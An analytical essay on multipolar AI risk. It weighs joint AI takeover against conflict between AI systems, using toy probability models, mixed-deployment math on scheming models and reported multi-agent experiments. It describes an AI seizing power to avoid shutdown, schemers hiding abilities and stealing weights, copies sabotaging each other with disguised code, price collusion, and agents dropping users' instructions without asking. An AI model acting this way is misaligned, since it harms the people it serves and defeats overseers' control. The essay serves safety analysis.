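Stefan Torges argues in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* that conflict between AI systems could still be a danger even if every developer succeeds in aligning its own AI. During the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, the American and Soviet governments regarded nuclear war as a moral catastrophe, yet they came close to starting one. Torges thinks each side would probably have preferred complete surrender to a full nuclear war. Two AIs that faithfully served such governments could end up in the same position.

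More intelligence might not help either. Torges doubts that a superintelligent Kennedy and Khrushchev would have been certain to avoid war, because two equally clever bargainers can still have incompatible ideas of an acceptable deal. Human cultures differ in this way. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide some money and the other accepts or rejects the offer, and a rejection leaves both with nothing. Torges cites research in which average offers by Western university students were typically 42% to 48%, while those across fifteen small-scale societies ranged from 25% to 57%. An AI that had learned to treat 25% as a normal offer might make it in good faith to one that had learned to reject anything below 40%.

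Torges expects such clashes to be more likely between systems whose developers work independently. Training usually penalises a system for failing to reach agreement with its training partners, so it learns to deal with partners like those, but the ones it meets later may be different.

It may be unwise to leave this problem to the AIs. Any common rule for bargaining would favour one side, so the AIs would first have to bargain over the rule, and they might fail at that for the same reason. Torges thinks developers are better placed to agree in advance, because they don't yet know which rule would favour their own system but know they want to avoid a war. Developers would lose this advantage if they waited until they could predict who would gain.

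### How one aggressor could draw in the rest

Even if most systems were peaceful, one aggressive AI might start a wider conflict. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* measures an AI's incentive to seize power by comparing the reward it expects from doing so with the reward it expects if it keeps working under people who might shut it down. In one example, the AI values each period's reward at 99% of the previous period's, and people have a 1% chance of shutting it down in each period. Seizing power is then the better choice for the AI if it would lose less than about 49 periods' worth of reward in doing so.

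By the same formula, a conflict between AIs could spread to people. Suppose a war between other AIs raises an AI's chance of being shut down to 10% per period, because frightened people are switching systems off. The AI would now give up as much as about 90 periods' reward to seize power. If seizing power meant giving up 60, the AI would cooperate with people in peacetime and seize power during the war, even though its goals had not changed.

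The paper conjectures, but does not prove, that one aggressor among several AIs could draw in the rest. Its proofs for a single AI assume that any attempt to seize power succeeds, which is much less plausible when there are rivals. The other AIs might also join forces with people against the aggressor. If ten factions were equally strong, an aggressor would face nine opponents, which might deter it from attacking. As with any alliance between AIs, it is uncertain whether the others would trust each other enough to unite in time.

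### Which conflicts would hurt people most?

Conflict between AIs can be good for people if it mainly weakens misaligned factions. Much depends on whether the factions attack things only AIs need or things people need too.

| Form of conflict | Damage to AI factions | Damage to people |
|---|---|---|
| informing people about a rival's plot | high | low |
| corrupting a rival's software | high | low, unless hospitals or banks rely on it |
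| destroying power stations | high | high |
| seizing land and electricity to build up arms | low | high |
| threatening people whom a rival cares about | low | high |
| releasing an engineered disease | low, once AIs don't need workers | very high |

If a conflict shut down power stations for a long time, the blackout could kill huge numbers of people before it disabled an AI faction with its own generators. AIs can't run without electricity. People lived without it for most of their history, but modern cities depend on it for water, food and medicine.

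A conflict between AI systems would probably be less dangerous to people if it broke out while the AIs still relied on human workers. At that stage, a faction that released a deadly virus would also damage the industry that keeps its own computers running. Once the faction was self-sufficient, a virus would do it almost no harm, and it might release one simply to deprive a rival of human allies.

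People could make some forms of conflict less harmful by keeping the infrastructure they need separate from what rival AI systems would attack. If data centres had their own power supply far from any city, a rival system could disable them without cutting power to hospitals. But people would also find it harder to switch those data centres off.

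## Which mix of similarity and difference gives the lowest total danger?

If differences between AI systems make a joint takeover less likely but war between them more likely, the safest population might lie somewhere between identical and unrelated goals. A simple model shows when this would be true. Let *h* measure how different the systems' final goals are, from 0 (identical) to 1 (unrelated). Suppose that the probability of a coordinated takeover is

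0.20 × (1 − *h*)²

and the probability of a catastrophic AI conflict is

0.10 × *h*².

These numbers are invented. In the model, takeover and conflict cannot both happen, so the total danger is the sum of their probabilities.

The total danger is lowest, at about 0.067, when *h* = 2/3. Beyond that point, moving the goals further apart raises the risk of conflict by more than it lowers the risk of takeover. The total is 0.20 when the goals are identical, all from takeover, and 0.10 when they are unrelated, all from conflict.

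If we replace the squares with square roots, the totals at the two ends stay the same, but every mixture is now worse than completely unrelated goals. Halfway along the scale, the total is 0.21. This happens because a small difference between goals now adds more conflict risk than it removes in takeover risk. Moving from *h* = 0 to *h* = 0.1 cuts takeover risk by 0.010 and adds 0.032 of conflict risk, whereas with squares the same step cuts takeover risk by 0.038 and adds only 0.001 of conflict risk.

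| Takeover risk | Conflict risk | Safest *h* | Total danger there |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20(1 − *h*)² | 0.10*h*² | 0.67 | 0.067 |
| 0.20(1 − *h*)² | 0.10*h* | 0.75 | 0.088 |
| 0.20(1 − *h*) | 0.10*h*² | 1 | 0.100 |
| 0.20√(1 − *h*) | 0.10√*h* | 1 | 0.100 |
| 0.20 at every *h* | 0.10*h*² | 0 | 0.200 |

Whether a mixture is best depends on the shapes of the two curves, which nobody has measured. The arguments in earlier sections conflict. Takeover risk might fall quickly at first as goals diverge, because copies that want the same world have nothing to argue about, and even a small disagreement changes that. It might instead stay high until goals are nearly opposed, because AIs with unrelated goals still gain a lot by taking over together. The last row describes the extreme case, in which AIs cooperate against humans equally well whatever their goals, so differences only add conflict.

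The answer also changes if most AI conflicts don't seriously harm people. If only one in five of the conflicts in the first row is catastrophic for people, the conflict risk is 0.02*h*². The safest *h* then rises to 0.91, with a total danger of 0.018, and completely unrelated goals are almost as safe, at 0.020. If conflicts were instead four times as dangerous as in the first row, the safest *h* would fall to one third. With square roots, the best choice stays at unrelated goals until the worst conflict risk exceeds the worst takeover risk, then jumps to identical goals.

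The safest mix may therefore change over time. Varied goals seem safest while AI factions still need human workers, because that need gives the factions a reason to spare people.

The model counts only dangers. Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* addresses a similar question about the people who hold power, but it also counts a benefit of difference. Groups with different values can trade, each giving way on what it cares about less. If trade between AI systems could also benefit people, the best *h* would be higher than the safest *h*.

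### How many honest systems are enough?

So far, the model leaves out the possibility that some systems are honest. *Ensuring safety in mixed deployment* (2026) considers a developer with several AI models, any of which might be scheming (pretending to be aligned while pursuing hidden goals). If the developer uses copies of one model, either all of them scheme or none do. Using several models makes both outcomes less likely.

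Which is safer depends on how danger grows with *x*, the share of systems that scheme. The post writes the probability of catastrophe as

*c* × *x*<sup>*η*</sup>,

where *c* is the probability if every system schemes and *η* sets the shape of the curve. If *η* is 3, a population in which half the systems scheme carries only an eighth of the full danger, because the honest half can usually stop the others. If *η* is 0.5, it carries 71% of the full danger.

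The post then supposes that training tends to produce schemers with probability *p*, and that each model independently turns out the opposite way with probability *ε*. For a large number of models, the probability of catastrophe is

*p* × *c* × (1 − *ε*)<sup>*η*</sup> + (1 − *p*) × *c* × *ε*<sup>*η*</sup>.

With *p* = 0.3 and *c* = 1, the danger is 30% for a population of copies (*ε* = 0). Raising *ε* to 0.1 lowers the danger to 22% if *η* is 3 but raises it to 51% if *η* is 0.5. The post concludes that some variety always helps when *η* is above 1. It also concludes that any variety hurts when *η* is below 1, but this is not always true. If *p* is 0.9 and *η* is 0.5, raising *ε* from 0 to 0.3 lowers the danger from 90% to 81%, because variety reduces the average number of schemers when training usually produces them.

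According to the post, *η* is probably above 1. An honest AI could point out hidden flaws in a schemer's code or reveal the signals that schemers use to coordinate. It could also do its best on tests of dangerous abilities, which would show people what the schemers were hiding. But a single schemer might copy itself to outside servers or build a biological weapon, and corrupting 5% of a research project might be enough to ruin it. These examples show that both shapes are possible, but not which is right.

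An earlier version, *The Case for Mixed Deployment*, works through an example with ten types of model. There is a 20% chance that all ten scheme and a 20% chance that none do. Otherwise each type schemes independently, with probability 10% for the most trusted type and 20% for each of the others. With *η* = 5, the danger is 26% if only the most trusted type is used and about 20% with the best mixture. Nearly all of that 20% comes from the case in which every type schemes. If Hubinger is right that developers will mostly succeed or fail together, that case is the likely one, and a mixture would help very little.

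A reader questioned the assumption that honest systems would reduce the risk so much. Suppose a misaligned AI monitored only by its own copies has a 30% chance of stealing its weights. If the whole population is equally likely to be aligned or misaligned, the overall risk of theft is 15%, so a half-and-half mixture is better only if its risk is lower than that. Halving the misaligned AI's opportunities may hardly help, since it needs to succeed only once. Most of the improvement would have to come from honest systems being better monitors, and the reader wasn't sure they would be good enough.

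Vaid's cheating experiments offer some evidence that honest AI systems do much more good by warning others directly than by merely behaving well. Vaid built networks of 256 coding agents, in which each agent could see the work of six neighbours, and planted one persistent cheater and 64 honest agents in each network. When the honest agents stayed silent, cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. When they posted warnings, it was 12% after three rounds. In a separate experiment, an honest agent's note in the shared record, explaining why it had given up on the task, made almost no difference. A drawback of Drexler's proposal to limit communication between AI systems is that the limits could also stop warnings from spreading.

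Neither post's calculation includes war between the honest systems and the schemers, but we can still work out how much war risk would cancel out a mixture's advantage. If *c* is 1, an even chance that all or none of the systems are schemers carries a 50% danger. With *η* = 3, a half-and-half mixture carries 12.5%, so it is safer as long as war adds less than 37.5 percentage points.

### Different goals, shared rules

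On a single scale, goals, reasoning and bargaining habits also have to vary together, although developers might be able to vary them separately. For example, they could try to keep final goals different while giving every system the same bargaining rules, so that their demands don't clash.

Torges, writing for the Center on Long-Term Risk, calls these "separate but compatible" systems. Developers probably can't write a bargaining rule directly into a neural network, but they could agree on what shapes it, for example by giving the same instructions to the people who rate their AIs' behaviour in negotiations, or by training their AIs in the same environments. More ambitiously, they could agree on a joint measure of welfare that all the systems try to maximise, and on ways to punish any system that departs from it.

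Once developers settled on a standard, none would gain by abandoning it alone, just as no driver gains by switching to the other side of the road. Settling on one is harder, because each standard favours some developers over others. Regulators could require developers to test each new system against the existing ones, so that later systems adapted to the first. But this would give developers another reason to race, since the first to release a system would get to choose the standard.

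Torges also considers having developers build one joint system, which would leave no separate AIs to bargain with each other. Torges prefers this option for preventing conflict, but in the total-danger model it moves the population to *h* = 0, where takeover risk is highest. Torges thinks developers are more likely to choose compatible systems anyway, because merging organisations is expensive, and knows of no case in which rivals merged just to solve a coordination problem.

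If AIs share a convention that prevents clashes in the 60-or-40 demand game, they can use it to divide the gains from a takeover as well as a disputed data centre. The joint measure of welfare looks especially risky because it gives AIs two things a cartel needs, a common objective and a way to punish members who break ranks. Written guidelines could be narrower, requiring an AI to split contested resources in a set way and to report any proposal to act against people, although a misaligned AI might follow only the first part. Surrogate goals seem to help plotters least, since they make threats less harmful without giving the AIs a way to agree.

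Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes something close to a test of this design, in which three copies of one Claude model had incompatible tasks. Each had to rewrite the same program in a different language, and none knew at first that the others existed. With every model tested, the copies soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They disabled each other's accounts and wrote programs that repeatedly shut down their rivals' work, sometimes disguising these programs as another agent's.

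Shared reasoning therefore didn't prevent a fight, but some models were much better at ending one. Copies of Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98% of 120 runs, though in some of those runs one copy had first locked out the others. Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never reached a settlement.

Many truces were good for people, because the agents removed their malicious code and asked a human to decide. In several Mythos 5 runs, the copies instead held a contest to see which language ran fastest, and the losers accepted the result. Nothing important was at stake, but the losers made peace by abandoning their instructions without asking the users who gave them.

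Training for cooperation can have a similar drawback. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Anderson, 2026) reports that OpenAI believes training agents to work under another agent's direction helped make them defer to each other in the Hugging Face attack. Anderson expects competitive training to make agents exploit and fight each other instead.

### Limits on size and changing partners

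Another design limits how much computing power any faction controls, without changing the AIs' goals or reasoning. If no faction may have more than 10%, a majority requires at least six factions. In the earlier example of a takeover worth 100, each member of a six-faction plot could expect 10 from joining, the same as from informing. If two factions each had half the computing power, each could expect 30 from joining. If each faction had a 5% chance of informing regardless of what it could gain, people would learn of the six-faction plot 26% of the time and of the two-faction plot 10% of the time.

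A limit could also prevent some wars by acting as a promise that a rising faction can't break. In the preventive-war example, A attacked because B's new data centre would cut A's chance of winning from 60% to 30%. If a limit had kept that chance from falling below 50%, the two sides could have reached a later settlement that A preferred to attacking immediately.

Unlike a shared bargaining rule, a size limit doesn't make it easier for AIs to agree on a plot. But someone has to enforce it, and it has to apply to groups of systems that act together, not to companies. Otherwise, ten companies might each stay within the limit while their systems formed only one or two large blocs. A strict limit also gives every faction a reason to hide its computing power, which would make it harder for rivals to judge each other's strength and avoid war.

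Idowu and colleagues suggest disrupting collusion by regularly introducing new agents, retiring old ones and moving agents between groups. Newcomers haven't learned the pattern of cooperation and can upset it. But turnover can also undermine a truce, which depends on partners expecting to meet again. Models in Tewolde and colleagues' experiments cooperated much less when their partners kept changing. Frequent turnover therefore makes sense for AIs that set prices or check code, where a breakdown in cooperation does people little harm, but not for AIs that control weapons.

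### Agentic neurodivergence

The designs above try to keep differences within limits. In *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution*, Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues (2026) are more enthusiastic about difference. Their paper is the research behind the King's College London proposal for AIs that check each other's extremes. They define agentic neurodivergence as deliberately giving AI agents different objectives, so that one might maximise welfare while another follows strict rules or looks for novelty.

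Their case starts from the claim that perfect alignment is mathematically impossible. Alan Turing proved that no procedure can tell, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop. The paper's supplement, *Supplementary Information of Neurodivergent Influenceability in Agentic AI*, describes an AI agent that runs another program in the background. The agent's answers settle if that program stops and keep changing if it doesn't. A procedure that could always predict whether an agent's answers will settle would therefore solve Turing's problem, so no such procedure exists.

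This proof concerns all possible agents, whereas developers need to know about the particular ones they build. No procedure could prove security properties for every program, but *Multipolar AI is Underrated* points out that engineers have proved them for seL4, the core of an operating system. Predicting whether an agent's answers will settle is also different from aligning it, because an agent could settle on harming people. And a group of agents is also a program, so if Turing's result meant that nobody could control one AI, it would also mean that nobody could guarantee that several AIs would keep each other in check.

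The supplement also asserts that if agents have unrelated objectives, the chance that all of them turn harmful falls exponentially as their number grows. With ten agents, each with an independent 10% chance of turning harmful, the chance that all ten do is one in ten billion. But agents with unrelated objectives may still share training data or a technical weakness, so their failures may not be independent. People could also be in danger long before every agent turned harmful. In the same example, the chance that at least one agent turns harmful is about 65%, and it rises with each agent added. If one harmful agent were enough to cause a catastrophe, more agents would mean more danger.

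The researchers ran ten debates on ethical questions, first among commercial models such as GPT-4 and then among open ones, and analysed 1,029 comments. In the commercial debates, a human expert provoked the models by arguing against putting human interests first. In the open debates, two of the models took the role of provoker, and one of them proposed letting AI govern to protect ecosystems. The researchers tracked when each agent's opinion shifted and grouped comments with similar meanings. The commercial models seldom changed their opinions and their comments formed at most five groups on a topic, while the open models changed their opinions often and their comments formed more than twelve groups.

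The 2025 preprint *Neurodivergent Influenceability as a Contingent Solution to the AI Alignment Problem*, by Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues, interprets the open models' variety as resilience. The open models were easier to sway than the commercial ones under these conditions, but the experiment can't show how much of this came from the models themselves, because one human challenged the commercial models while two AIs challenged the open ones. An AI that others can talk out of a harmful position may also be just as easy to talk into one, and the preprint reports that two of the open models often agreed with the provocateurs.

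The debates also tested only what the models said, not whether they would plot or fight. Huang, Zhao and colleagues found in *On the Dynamics of Multi-Agent LLM Communities Driven by Value Diversity* that simulated communities with more diverse values kept those values more stable. That stability would help if the values were good, but it would make misaligned agents harder to correct.

### Four populations compared

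The table compares four populations on both risks and marks the basis for each judgment. "Evidence" means low-stakes experiments on current AI systems, "analogy" means comparison with human conflicts, and "argument" means reasoning or models with invented numbers.

| Population | Risk of joint takeover | Risk of destructive conflict |
|---|---|---|
| copies of one system | highest, if they are misaligned and want the same world (argument) | low if they want the same world (argument), but substantial if they have incompatible tasks (evidence) |
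| two equal rivals | fairly high, because only two have to agree (argument) | highest (analogy) |
| many small factions | low if they decide independently (argument, with limited evidence from pricing games) | frequent fights over resources, but fewer decisive wars (analogy) |
| aligned and misaligned systems | lower if the honest ones speak up (evidence from cheating experiments) | high, with people as likely targets (argument) |

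Copies of one system also tend to make the same mistake at the same time. When Anthropic asked 30 copies to build a game together, 18 of them independently chose the same name for their first branch of the code. In another experiment, copies sharing a computing system flooded it with automated requests. In one run they submitted 2.4 million jobs, of which the system accepted 117. Copies acting as sellers also colluded easily. With a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round, and without one they still matched each other's prices to the penny. Anderson recommends that developers monitor AIs with models from a different family, so that whatever corrupts the agents is less likely to corrupt the monitor too.

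Two equal rivals look most dangerous overall. Each would get half the prize from a joint takeover, more than members of any larger group would get, and only two systems could inform on the plan. If they can't agree, they face each other with no third party to ally with. The judgment about conflict rests mostly on evidence from ethnic civil wars, so it could be wrong for AI.

Many small factions look safest as long as no faction can cause a catastrophe alone. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* generally favours having many powers, but warns that many actors could get the means to make biological weapons or launch devastating cyberattacks. If each faction had an independent 1% chance of using such a weapon in a given year, the chance of at least one attack that year would be about 2% with two factions and 10% with ten. In that case, limiting the number of factions could matter more than limiting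 their size.

The mixture of aligned and misaligned systems is the only one of the four that is sure to give people AI allies. However, Vaid's honest agents risked nothing by warning others about a faulty test, whereas an honest faction that exposed a plot might be attacked. A developer who could reliably align every system would have no reason to include a misaligned one, but the mixture makes sense as a hedge for developers who can't tell which of their training methods have worked.
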